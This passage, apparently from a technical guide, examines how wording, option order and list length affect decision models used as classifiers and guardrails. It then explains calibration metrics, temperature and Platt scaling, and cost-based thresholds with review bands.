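One remedy is to use neutral names such as A and B and put all the meaning in the definitions. Jev's accuracy on yes/no questions was about 71% with either neutral or meaningful names. But on questions with 3 to 16 options, replacing the names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. A team therefore has to test neutral names on its own model. If it keeps meaningful names, they must agree with the definitions.

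### How much restating a rule matters

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan et al., 2026) measures how accuracy depends on the wording of the question. It generates cases from templates, so the models can't have memorized them, and computes the right answers from rules stated in the questions. The cases are of seven kinds: support tickets, tickets in four other languages, phishing emails, search results, system logs, requests to check against a company policy, and prompts that a guardrail might have to block. The researchers tested Jev, two versions of Laya, three sizes of Kev, and two ordinary language models that had to answer with an option's letter.

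Many questions were too easy to separate the better models. For example, Jev and the two larger Kev models almost always sent a ticket to the right queue. The most revealing question asked for a ticket's priority from 0 to 4. The rule starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if they want something done, and 2 if they can't use the product or money is at stake. It then adds 1 for an angry customer and 1 for a gold or enterprise account, up to 4. So an angry enterprise customer who wants a new email address on the account, but can still log in, gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

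Each model applied this rule, in its original wording and five paraphrases, to 500 tickets. Always giving the most common priority would have been right 33.8% of the time.

| Model | Median accuracy | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B (language model) | 67.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (language model) | 52.1% | 33.2% | 58.4% |
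| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 38.2% | 52.8% |
| Laya (typed-decisions version) | 38.3% | 34.7% | 41.2% |
| Laya (English version) | 34.3% | 22.0% | 37.2% |
| Kev-0.8B | 28.2% | 23.6% | 35.8% |

Jev was the most accurate model, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across rewordings of the same rule. Jev with its worst wording was about as accurate as Gemma with its best. One Laya version's accuracy varied little, but it was barely better than guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so its narrow range is not evidence of robustness.

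Jev's wrong answers were always one level off. It added the points for anger and account type correctly, but overestimated the urgency of requests where the customer could still use the product and no money was at stake. Splitting the rule into separate questions might fix this.

Simpler questions typically have a range smaller than 24 points. When the researchers reworded the question of whether an email was phishing, Jev's accuracy stayed between 98.4% and 99.8%. *DecisionPivot* (2026), another benchmark, reports that one paraphrase of the question changed the top option in 1.5% to 4.7% of cases across four systems. The priority range also compares the best and worst of six wordings, whereas an average over single paraphrases hides the extremes.

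The three families of models failed in different ways. Jev's main weaknesses were its sensitivity to wording and its probabilities, which were too low for its accuracy on the ticket and phishing questions. Kev's larger models were steadier, but they applied the priority rule only partly and took several seconds per request with very long lists of options. Laya was the least accurate on questions that require applying a rule. Its accuracy at choosing a queue fell by about 30 points when the whole ticket was in capital letters. It also largely ignored negation. When asked whether a customer was calm, it answered much as if asked whether the customer was angry.

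A small classifier trained on similar generated cases answered every ticket and phishing question correctly in every wording. Its input is the case without the question, so rewording the question can't change its answer. Real messages vary more than these templates, so a team shouldn't expect perfect accuracy on them. But a team with enough labelled cases and a stable rule can avoid the wording problem by training a classifier.

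### Order and format

Language models often favour options in certain positions. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options changed about a third of the answers on each of two tasks, averaged over eleven models. Models trained to make decisions are usually less affected. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which used questions about images, reordering changed 10.6% of answers for eight decision models and 21.4% for five of the base models they build on.

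Laya had the worst results. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested it on picking the better of two responses, with each pair shown in both orders. On 1,037 of 1,500 pairs, Laya chose whichever response came second both times, so its choice on those pairs depended on position alone.

A low rate of changes can also mislead when a model gives almost every question the same answer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped the answer options in questions about social stereotypes, which changed 22% to 33% of Laya's answers but only about 1% of Jev's. Jev almost always chose "unknown" on these questions, so very few of its answers could change.

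Reordering the options changes more answers when the list is longer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that reordering changed 2.7% of Gemma 4 12B's answers to banking requests with two options, and 7.7% with twenty. The changes occurred mainly where the model was unsure. A program can ask the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the probabilities for each option. This doubles the number of model calls, but if the two answers differ, that is also a good reason to send the case to a person.

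Small changes in how the options are formatted can also affect accuracy. When Rafe and Das gave the open model this-that-model-1.0 only the options' definitions, instead of each name and definition joined by a colon, its accuracy rose by 6.8 points on CLINC-150 but fell by 1.1 points on typed-decisions, so there is no single best format.

### How many options a question can hold

Rafe and Das tested the same 600 CLINC-150 requests with lists of 5, 20, 50 and 150 intents to measure the effect of list length. Every list included the right intent.

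| Model | 5 options | 20 options | 50 options | 150 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (label-likelihood baseline) | 99.5% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Jev | 99.0% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| decider-2b (trained on this dataset) | 99.5% | 97.8% | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| Kev-9B | 98.0% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Kev-0.8B | 93.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Laya (multilingual version) | 94.3% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
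| Laya (English version) | 93.2% | 85.2% | 2.0% | refused |

Most models lost accuracy gradually as the list of options grew, probably because a longer list contains more intents that resemble the right one. Laya failed suddenly because of an input limit. Its English version reserves 192 tokens for the options, and 50 options needed 302. The software cut off every definition and left only the names, which in this test were meaningless codes such as "o1". The model then mostly chose by position. Ten options with definitions of 20 tokens each would exceed the limit, so a team should check the limit even for short lists.

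The token limit may not be the only reason Laya fails on long lists of options. When Sharma and colleagues had it choose the most relevant passage, its accuracy fell to almost zero before the list reached 100 options, and raising the limit did not help. On the same task, Jev chose the right passage every time, even from 255 options.

Extra options also change the probabilities even when nobody would choose them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* started with two-option questions, each offering the right answer and its strongest rival, and then added other options. On banking requests, adding an unrelated news topic changed Jev's top choice in 5.6% of cases, although the new option received at most 0.1% of the probability. Repeating the same question unchanged changed the top choice in about 1% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it in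 14.7%.

The researchers measured how added options changed the odds between the two original ones (one probability divided by the other), using only cases in which both had a real chance. One added option typically multiplied or divided the odds by a factor between 1.2 and 1.7, and a list of 255 options by about 2.7. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.70 and its rival 0.30, so the odds are 2.33. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the right answer's probability to 0.86, and dividing them by 2.7 lowers it to 0.46. When the researchers filled the list with unrelated options, accuracy over all cases fell only from 85.3% to 81.4%. Long lists therefore distort the probabilities more than they change which option the model chooses, and a team has to reset its threshold whenever the list changes.

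Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids this distortion but is less accurate. Picking the option with the highest probability of yes gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking a single multiple-choice question.

Another approach is to choose in two stages, as TypeSafe says Jev itself does for long lists. Rafe and Das tested a different two-stage procedure, in which their program first asked for one of ten broad domains and then for one of the 15 intents in that domain. By their estimate, this would have lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.3% to 67.3%, because Jev often chose the wrong domain. It raised the accuracy of Laya's multilingual version from 0.5% to 30.2%, which is still far too low for a router.

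### Related questions can get inconsistent answers

If the probability that a claim is true is 0.7, the probability that it is not true must be 0.3. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether Jev's answers follow such rules. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label of each text, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?" This gave 480 pairs of answers, and the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

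Jev's probabilities for a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeats would explain. In 32 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5, so a program using that cutoff would have accepted both statements or rejected both. Jev was also biased towards yes. When each of the three labels had its own yes/no question, their probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Each label's probability also differed by 0.09 on average between its yes/no question and a choice question with all three labels.

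Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, did worse. It missed by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability of its first token, and by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities. TypeSafe notes that separate questions need not satisfy these rules, because a yes/no question judges one statement alone while a choice question compares options.

A threshold therefore applies only to the wording it was set for. If a guardrail blocks a request when "Is this harmful?" gets at least 0.8, a developer can't replace the question with "Is this harmless?" and block at 0.2 or less. Jev's inconsistencies were largest when it was unsure, which is also when a threshold matters most. Rewording a question as a less literal negation is riskier still. Sharma and colleagues found that asking Jev "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" instead of whether the message was phishing lowered its accuracy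 by 23 points.

### Testing the wording

A team can test its wording on about 200 cases from the tuning set. It first sends every case twice without any change and counts how many decisions differ, which gives the level of random variation. Then it makes one kind of edit at a time and compares the results with the original run:

1. **Paraphrase.** Write at least five restatements of the question, have a second person confirm that they mean the same, and run the cases with each one.
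2. **Reorder.** Reverse the list of options, then try a few random orders. Leave the levels of a score question in their natural order.
3. **Rename neutrally.** Replace the names with A, B and C and keep the definitions.
4. **Swap names.** Exchange the names of two options and keep the definitions in place. Compare which definition the model chose, because the returned name should change.
5. **Negate.** Ask the opposite question and subtract the probability of yes from 1 before comparing it with the original.
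6. **Add a distractor.** Add an option that is clearly wrong for every case. In a separate run, add a paraphrase of an existing option.

After each edit to the wording, the team should count how many of the gate's actions changed, because accuracy can stay the same even when many do. Suppose a guardrail checks 200 requests. With the first wording, it allows 5 attacks and blocks 15 harmless requests. With the second, it allows the same 5 attacks plus 10 more, and blocks only 5 of the same 15 harmless requests. Accuracy is 90% with both wordings, but 20 decisions have changed and the number of fail-open errors has tripled.

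*SecJev* (2026) tested decision models for security tasks with 100 questions per task. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the nine-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 95% to 89% on one task and raised it from 88% to 95% on another. Across all 1,400 questions, the total number of correct answers fell by just one. On a third task, 23% of the answers changed while accuracy changed by one percentage point.

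If an edit changes no more decisions than rerunning the original wording does, the wording is probably stable, although zero changes in 200 cases are still compatible with a true change rate of about 1.5%. If the edit changes many more, the team should read the affected cases. These often depend on the same vague phrase in the rule, which the team can replace with an explicit condition. Text written to steer the model needs a separate test.

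The team should run these tests with the same set of questions per request as the finished gate will use, because asking questions together can change some models' answers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found that asking two questions together changed 11.7% to 22.4% of the yes/no answers of Tev1-0.8B, a small open model, and 0.1% to 0.2% of those of the larger Tev1-4B. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to a request had no measurable effect on Jev's answers.

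## Checking whether the probabilities are right

A model can give the same answer however a question is worded and still assign it the wrong probability. If a guardrail allows a request whenever "harmless" gets a probability of at least 0.9, the team needs to know what share of the allowed requests are harmless. It can find out only by comparing the model's probabilities with labelled cases.

### Calibration and ranking are different

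Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right across a group of answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that calibration implies nothing about any single answer.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.60 on the 80 it gets right and 0.55 on the 20 it gets wrong. Its ranking is perfect, because a threshold of 0.58 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but it is poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.59 and an accuracy of 80%. A model can also be calibrated without ranking well. If 20% of emails are spam, a filter that gives every email a 0.2 probability of spam is perfectly calibrated but can't rank spam above other email.

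A model can have a low calibration error and still be wrong almost every time. On the CLINC-150 test, which has 150 intents, Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of 0.032 for Jev and 0.031 for Laya's multilingual version, but Jev was right 91.3% of the time and Laya 0.5%. Laya's calibration error was low because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy.

A team can repair poor calibration with a simple formula and some labelled cases. Poor ranking needs a better model or a better question.

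### Measures of calibration

A reliability plot shows how well a model is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes how a program draws one. It sorts the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The plot doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only five answers. It helps to print the counts beside the points.

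The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. For example, with 100 answers in three bins:

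| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 45% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.060. For a yes/no question, a team can instead compare the model's probability of yes with the share of cases where the answer was yes.

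The ECE depends on the width of the bins. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.61 and are right 69% of the time, and the other half have 0.69 and are right 61% of the time, the bin shows no gap because confidence and accuracy both average 0.65. Narrower bins avoid this but hold fewer answers, so chance inflates the ECE. In a bin of 20 answers from a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8, the measured accuracy differs from 0.8 by 0.07 on average. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues keep the model's confidences, simulate right and wrong answers as if the model were perfectly calibrated, and compute the ECE of 200 simulations. If the real ECE is no more than about 1.5 times the simulated average, chance could explain it.

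When a label is rare, the ECE can look excellent even if the probabilities are far off. If 1% of requests are attacks and a guardrail's probabilities of attack average 3%, the ECE can be as low as 0.02, although the model overstates the rate of attacks threefold. Most of the probabilities will also be close to zero, so nearly all the cases fall into one or two bins, and the error in the few that might be attacks hardly affects the ECE.

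The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, where the right option counts as 1 and every other option as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

The content filter gives probabilities of 0.665 for allow, 0.245 for block and 0.090 for review. If "allow" is right, the score is 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.18. If "block" is right, it is 0.665² + 0.755² + 0.090² = 1.02. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. For yes/no questions, many researchers use only the probability of yes, which gives half this score.

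A model gets the best Brier score on average by giving the true probability. If the answer to some kind of question is yes 70% of the time, a model that always gives 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 in the yes/no version, while one that always gives 0.5 or 0.9 has 0.25. The spam filter that gave every email 0.2 shows that the ECE lacks this property. However, the Brier score also depends on how well the model ranks cases and how hard they are, so it is useful for comparing models on the same cases but can't show by itself that a model is calibrated.

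### Three tests of Jev with different results

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) tested Jev on messages from Banking77, with all 77 intents as options for each message. The whole run cost $0.094. Jev got 79.5% of the messages right with an average confidence of 88.1%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086, which equals the gap between those two figures. The ECE would have been larger than that gap if Jev had been clearly underconfident at some confidence levels, so it must have been overconfident or close to calibrated at practically every level.

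The overconfidence was worst in the middle of the scale. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. A team that took 0.65 at face value would expect 35 of 100 such messages to go to the wrong place, but 56 would. Jev was also overconfident at the top of the scale. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and Islam found that 97.5% of these were right. If Jev rounds to two decimals, 1.00 means at least 0.995, so at least 99.5% should have been right. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

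In 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the right intent a probability of exactly 0. These messages account for about 30% of its errors. A program can't correct these errors by trying Jev's second choice, but it can still send the messages to a person if the top option's probability is low. The earlier finding that Jev never returned a zero in 2.4 million answers comes from yes/no questions only.

In a second measurement on the same dataset, Rafe and Das found a similar result, with an accuracy of 82.1% and an ECE of 0.073 on 616 Banking77 messages.

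On police reports, by contrast, Jev's probabilities were too high. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, had it read descriptions of Texas road crashes and answer 16 yes/no questions about each, such as whether a driver was using a phone. Three people labelled 400 of the reports using the same definitions, without seeing Jev's answers, and produced 2,416 usable judgments. Jev ranked the cases well, but its probabilities of yes averaged 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7%. An agency that added up the probabilities to estimate how common these factors are would overstate them by about 80%. The calibration error was still only 0.023 because yes answers are rare.

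The researchers fitted a straight line between the log-odds of Jev's probabilities and the log-odds of the true answers. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Jev's slope was 1.63, which means its probabilities were not extreme enough, and its intercept was −0.82. On this fit, a probability of 0.9 from Jev corresponds to a true frequency of 94%, 0.5 to 31% and 0.1 to 1.2%. The probability Jev gave to yes was therefore too low when it was fairly sure of a yes, and far too high when the answer was no. The second error affected far more cases, so the average probability was too high.

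Part of that excess comes from rounding. The lowest probability Jev returned on these questions was 0.01, or 1%, but the police forms record phone use in only 0.43% of crashes. Even if Jev had returned 0.01 for every report, the average would have been 0.57 percentage points too high. For mentions of pregnancy, the rarest factor, 80% of the average probability came from reports that Jev scored at 0.01.

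The most extreme result comes from a GitHub report, quoted by Islam, in which Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time, which is within chance variation of the expected one in six. This is a stress test, since few gates have to predict dice rolls. Language models made similar mistakes before decision models existed. *Language Model Probabilities are* (2024) reports that GPT-4o gave a 99.7% probability to drawing a red marble from a bag of 99 red and 98 blue ones, when the correct probability is about 50%.

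Jev has got at least one other chance question wrong besides the die. *MMDM* (2026) describes drawing three records from a set of nine that includes one incomplete record. The draw scores 3 if it contains the incomplete record and 4 if it doesn't. The incomplete record is drawn one time in three, so the probability of a 3 is 0.333. Jev gave it 0.590, Perplexity's model 0.649 and Microsoft's 0.191. A gate that relies on the probability of an event, such as a customer disputing a charge, needs its own test against real outcomes.

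*Intern-Decision* (2026) has 96 cases with known probabilities, and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.130 for Jev. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated it from Jev's separate "confidence" field, which can differ from its top probability. In one case with two options, the top probability was 0.82 and the confidence field was 0.63. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, the confidence field need not match the share of right answers, so a team should test the top probability or the probability of yes instead.

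### How an average can hide the errors

Studies that combine many tasks report better calibration. In *General Decision Models* (2026), which covers 36 datasets, Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053 and an accuracy of 78.4%. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev's ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers to choice questions from 22 datasets.

Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) can be low because errors cancel out. Suppose a gate uses a model to answer two questions, 500 times each, and the model's confidence is always 0.80. If it is right 95% of the time on the first question and 65% on the second, its pooled accuracy is 80% and its pooled ECE is 0. Yet the ECE on each question is 0.15, and the model's overconfidence on the second lets bad cases through.

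Large datasets can also dominate the pooled ECE. If one dataset has 9,000 answers and an ECE of 0.02, and four others have 250 answers each and an ECE of 0.17, the pooled ECE is at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.035. The median dataset has an ECE of 0.17, almost five times as high. In the 22-dataset study, three datasets supplied 63% of the answers. The study's median error was also 0.028, but its unweighted average was 0.061, so a few datasets must have been much worse than the rest.

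Jev's calibration error has ranged from 0.02 to 0.25, depending on the task:

| Task | Jev's calibration error | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, yes/no questions | 0.023 | Rafe and Das |
| CLINC-150, 150 intents | 0.032 | Rafe and Das |
| typed-decisions, invoices and other workflows | 0.033 | Rafe and Das |
| Banking77, 77 intents | 0.086 | Islam |
| Yes/no questions where several labels can apply | 0.168 | *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* |
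| GoEmotions, six emotions | 0.203 | Rafe and Das |
| Four social-science tasks, pooled | 0.251 | Rafe and Das |

The studies used different bins, so small differences between rows mean little. The value for crash reports is low in large part because the labels are rare.

### TypeSafe's claim of calibrated output

In its launch post, TypeSafe promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer, but the post contains no calibration figures. According to Islam, the company states in the post that it uses the predictions of the largest and most expensive external models as its reference. Tang and Zheng describe the company's published evaluations as comparisons with the average answer of two frontier models.

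A model's probabilities can agree with a larger model's and still be wrong. If the reference models give 0.9 to a group of answers of which only 70% are right, and Jev does too, Jev matches the reference exactly but is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Larger models are sometimes miscalibrated. On the social-science tasks, the probabilities that Gemma-4-31B wrote out had a calibration error of 0.258, about the same as Jev's. Only one of the two frontier models that Rafe and Das tried on the crash reports was calibrated as delivered.

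Some evidence favours TypeSafe. *General Decision Models* found that the strongest decision models were better calibrated than every text-generating model it tested. *MMDM* found that Jev and Perplexity's model had the lowest errors among five decision models, while Microsoft's had the highest and was overconfident over much of the upper range. Training for calibration, which TypeSafe says it used, can reward a model most for giving honest probabilities on the training data, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new task.

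The claim is fair in the sense that Jev is often better calibrated than a general language model, but buyers can't assume that answers with a probability of 0.9 will be right nine times in ten on their own question. The size and direction of the error vary by task, so no single correction works for every task.

### Temperature scaling

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. With T = 2, the content filter's scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and its probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with the same accuracy.

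To find the temperature, a program tries different values on labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the right option. *Beveridge* (2026), which describes a family of open decision models, tries only eight values, from 0.5 to 3.0, for each type of question.

A hosted model usually returns only probabilities, but the program can still apply a temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing each result by their sum. When T is 2, this means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are 0.815, 0.495 and 0.300, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 again.

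Rounding limits this method because changing the temperature has no effect when Jev returns 1.00 for one option and 0.00 for the rest. Jev did this in about three quarters of its answers in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and presumably in most of the 41% in Islam's test. The program also has to replace zeros with a small value such as 0.0001 when it computes the log loss, which would otherwise be infinite.

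Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order within each case, but it can change which cases have the highest confidence. For example, on a question with eleven options, one email might get 0.60 for the top option and 0.40 for a single rival, while another gets 0.65 for the top option and 0.035 for each of the other ten. With T = 2, the first email's confidence falls to 0.55 and the second's to 0.30. Different emails may then pass the threshold, so a team has to choose its threshold after the correction.

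### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A temperature can't fix a yes/no question on which the model says yes too readily, because it always leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Platt scaling can. It uses the same kind of line that Rafe and Das fitted to the crash reports:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The slope b makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and the intercept a moves them all up or down. When a = 0, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/b.

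Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, not just a line. It sorts the cases by probability and, wherever a higher probability goes with a lower share of right answers, merges those neighbours and gives them their joint share. It repeats this until the corrected values never fall as the original ones rise. The corrected values form steps, and each step needs enough cases of its own. Cases on the same step get the same corrected probability, so a threshold can't separate them.

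Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the error on the crash reports from 0.0231 to 0.0069, measured on reports the researchers had not used for fitting. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it did no better on error and left the probabilities somewhat too extreme, with a slope of 0.77 compared with 0.97 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling seems the safer choice for a few hundred labels.

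Rafe and Das also fitted a separate Platt correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 yes cases. This reduced the median error from 0.026 to 0.003 and lowered the error on every question except vehicle defects, where Jev missed almost half of the true cases.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are made for two outcomes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) extends them to long lists of options by reducing each answer to a yes/no question, whether the top option is correct. This corrects the top option's probability but not the other options' probabilities, which is enough for a gate that only compares the top probability with a threshold.

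### How many labels a correction needs

A temperature is a single number, so a few labels are enough to fit it. Islam reduced the median error on the remaining Banking77 messages from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labels, and to 0.058 with 400. The extra 350 labels made almost no difference because most of the remaining error was of a kind that one temperature can't remove.

Checking a correction to a model's probabilities takes more labels than fitting it, so any extra labels should go to the check. If a model is right 90% of the time at a certain confidence, its measured accuracy on 100 such answers will usually fall between 84% and 96%, but on 20 answers it can be as low as 75%.

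For rare labels, the number of positive cases matters more than the total number of cases. To get enough positives, Rafe and Das chose more reports from the middle and top of Jev's probability range than a random sample would contain. They then weighted the reports so that the results matched the full set. Without the weights, they would have corrected the probabilities as if the rare factors were common.

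### Why a temperature doesn't carry over to other questions

Some open models come with a temperature built in. Kev-9B's is 2.30, which its developers fitted on questions with few options. On the typed-decisions questions, which have two to five options, it lowered the error slightly, from 0.092 to 0.087. But on CLINC-150, which has 150 intents, it raised the error from 0.051 to 0.377.

The softmax explains most of this. Suppose the top option's score is 8 higher than the score of every other option. With K options and temperature T, its probability is

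p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−8/T))

| Options | T = 1 | T = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.915 |
| 150 | 0.952 | 0.179 |

A higher temperature gives every other option a larger share of the probability. The top option loses little when there are three others, but it loses most of its probability when there are 149. Kev-9B's answers were still mostly right, so its confidence was far too low. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have sent many correct answers to a person. When Rafe and Das fitted a new temperature on CLINC-150 itself, the calibration error fell to 0.046.

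Even with similar lists of options, one temperature may not suit every topic. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a single temperature reduced the pooled error of all three models in the family but raised the four-billion-parameter model's error on financial questions from 1.40% to 1.77%. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits a temperature for each type of question, and notes that this can't help when the model is overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on another of the same type. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), temperatures fitted on the researchers' own calibration questions improved the benchmark scores of several models but lowered Jev's.

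It is also unclear whether a correction still works after the model is updated. Tang and Zheng found that nearly all the early studies tested the same version of Jev, so the results don't show how much its probabilities change between versions.

### A procedure for each question and model version

A team should go through these steps for every question its gate asks, using the calibration set it put aside earlier:

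1. **Fix everything that affects the probabilities.** Request an exact version, such as jev-1.13.0, because the name "jev-latest" can point to a new model without notice. Keep the wording, the list of options and the set of questions per request the same as in the finished gate. Store the version and the unrounded answer, if the service returns them.
2. **Collect the labels.** A few hundred random cases are a reasonable start for common labels. For a rare label, add cases from the middle and top of the probability range until there are at least 20 positives, and weight them back to their true share.
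3. **Plot before correcting.** Draw the reliability plot with the number of cases in each bin. Compute the ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of cases, the Brier score, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Compare the ECE with what a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. If it is no higher, leave the probabilities alone.
4. **Fit the simplest correction that matches the plot.** Use a temperature for a choice question on which the model is generally too sure or too unsure. Use Platt scaling for a yes/no question on which it says yes too often or too rarely. Try isotonic regression only if the plot still shows a clear bend and there are enough cases on both sides of it.
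5. **Test the correction on other cases.** Fit it on half of the calibration set, measure the error on the other half, and then exchange the halves. Keep all messages from one customer in the same half. If the error doesn't fall in both directions, use the original probabilities.
6. **Look at groups separately.** Repeat the plot for each language, product or type of customer with enough cases. If two groups err in opposite directions, give each its own correction, provided the program knows the group when the request arrives.
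7. **Save the correction with its question and version.** Fit it again after a change to the model, the wording or the list of options, and check it when the share of each label in the traffic changes.

A team should log the original probabilities as well as the corrected ones. If it keeps only the corrected ones, it will have to run old cases through the model again to fit a new correction, and that version of the model may no longer be available.

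## Choosing the threshold

Once a team has corrected its model's probabilities, it has to choose a threshold, the probability at which the program acts. The best threshold depends mainly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The team also has to check the threshold on cases it didn't use to choose it.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a guardrail gives a request a probability p of being an attack. Let C_FN be the cost of a fail-open error, or miss, and C_FP the cost of a fail-closed error, or wrong block (FN and FP stand for false negative and false positive). Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking costs no more than allowing when

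p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048. The guardrail will block many requests that are probably harmless, but this does less total harm than allowing them. Of 100 requests with an attack probability of 0.05, five are attacks. Allowing all 100 causes 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm, while blocking them causes 95.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse it is to miss an attack than to block a harmless request, so a team doesn't need an exact figure for either. It can ask how many harmless requests it would block to stop one more attack. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 0.048, and if the answer is one, it is 0.50.

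### Two thresholds with a review band

If a person can check doubtful cases, the program has a third action with its own cost, C_R. Review is the cheapest action when p lies between two thresholds:

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

For example, suppose each attack an email filter delivers costs $100, each harmless email it removes costs $5, and each review costs $1. The filter should deliver emails whose probability of being an attack is below 0.01, remove those above 0.80, and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review cost more than $4.76, it would never be the cheapest action, and the filter should use a single threshold of 0.048. The email-security company Abnormal describes the same arrangement of delivery, review and automatic removal.

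The threshold can also vary from case to case. In an approval gate for refunds, a wrong payment might lose the full amount, while an employee's check costs $4. The program should pay a $20 refund by itself if the probability that it is invalid is at most 4/20, or 0.20. For a $2,000 refund, the limit is 0.002. Jev's yes/no probabilities never go below 0.01, so without a correction the program could never pay a $2,000 refund by itself.

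These formulas assume that reviewers are always right. If they miss one attack in ten, each review has an additional expected cost of 0.1 × p × C_FN, which narrows the band. The band also determines the reviewers' workload. If 4% of a random sample falls inside it, a service with a million messages a day will need 40,000 reviews a day. A team that can't staff this has to accept more errors or find a model that puts fewer cases in the band.

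### When acting on the probabilities costs more

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are right. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the ticket-priority question described earlier. An answer cost 2 units for each level it was too low and 1 unit for each level it was too high. With more than two options, the rule is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.6 and level 3 a probability of 0.4, choosing level 2 has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and choosing level 3 has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The rule therefore selects level 3, although level 2 is more likely.

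The table compares this rule with taking the most probable answer. The costs are per 10,000 tickets. Always answering "level 2" would cost 12,120.

| Model | Most probable answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev-9B | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev-4B | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev-0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya (typed-decisions version) | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya (English version) | 12,740 | 11,840 |

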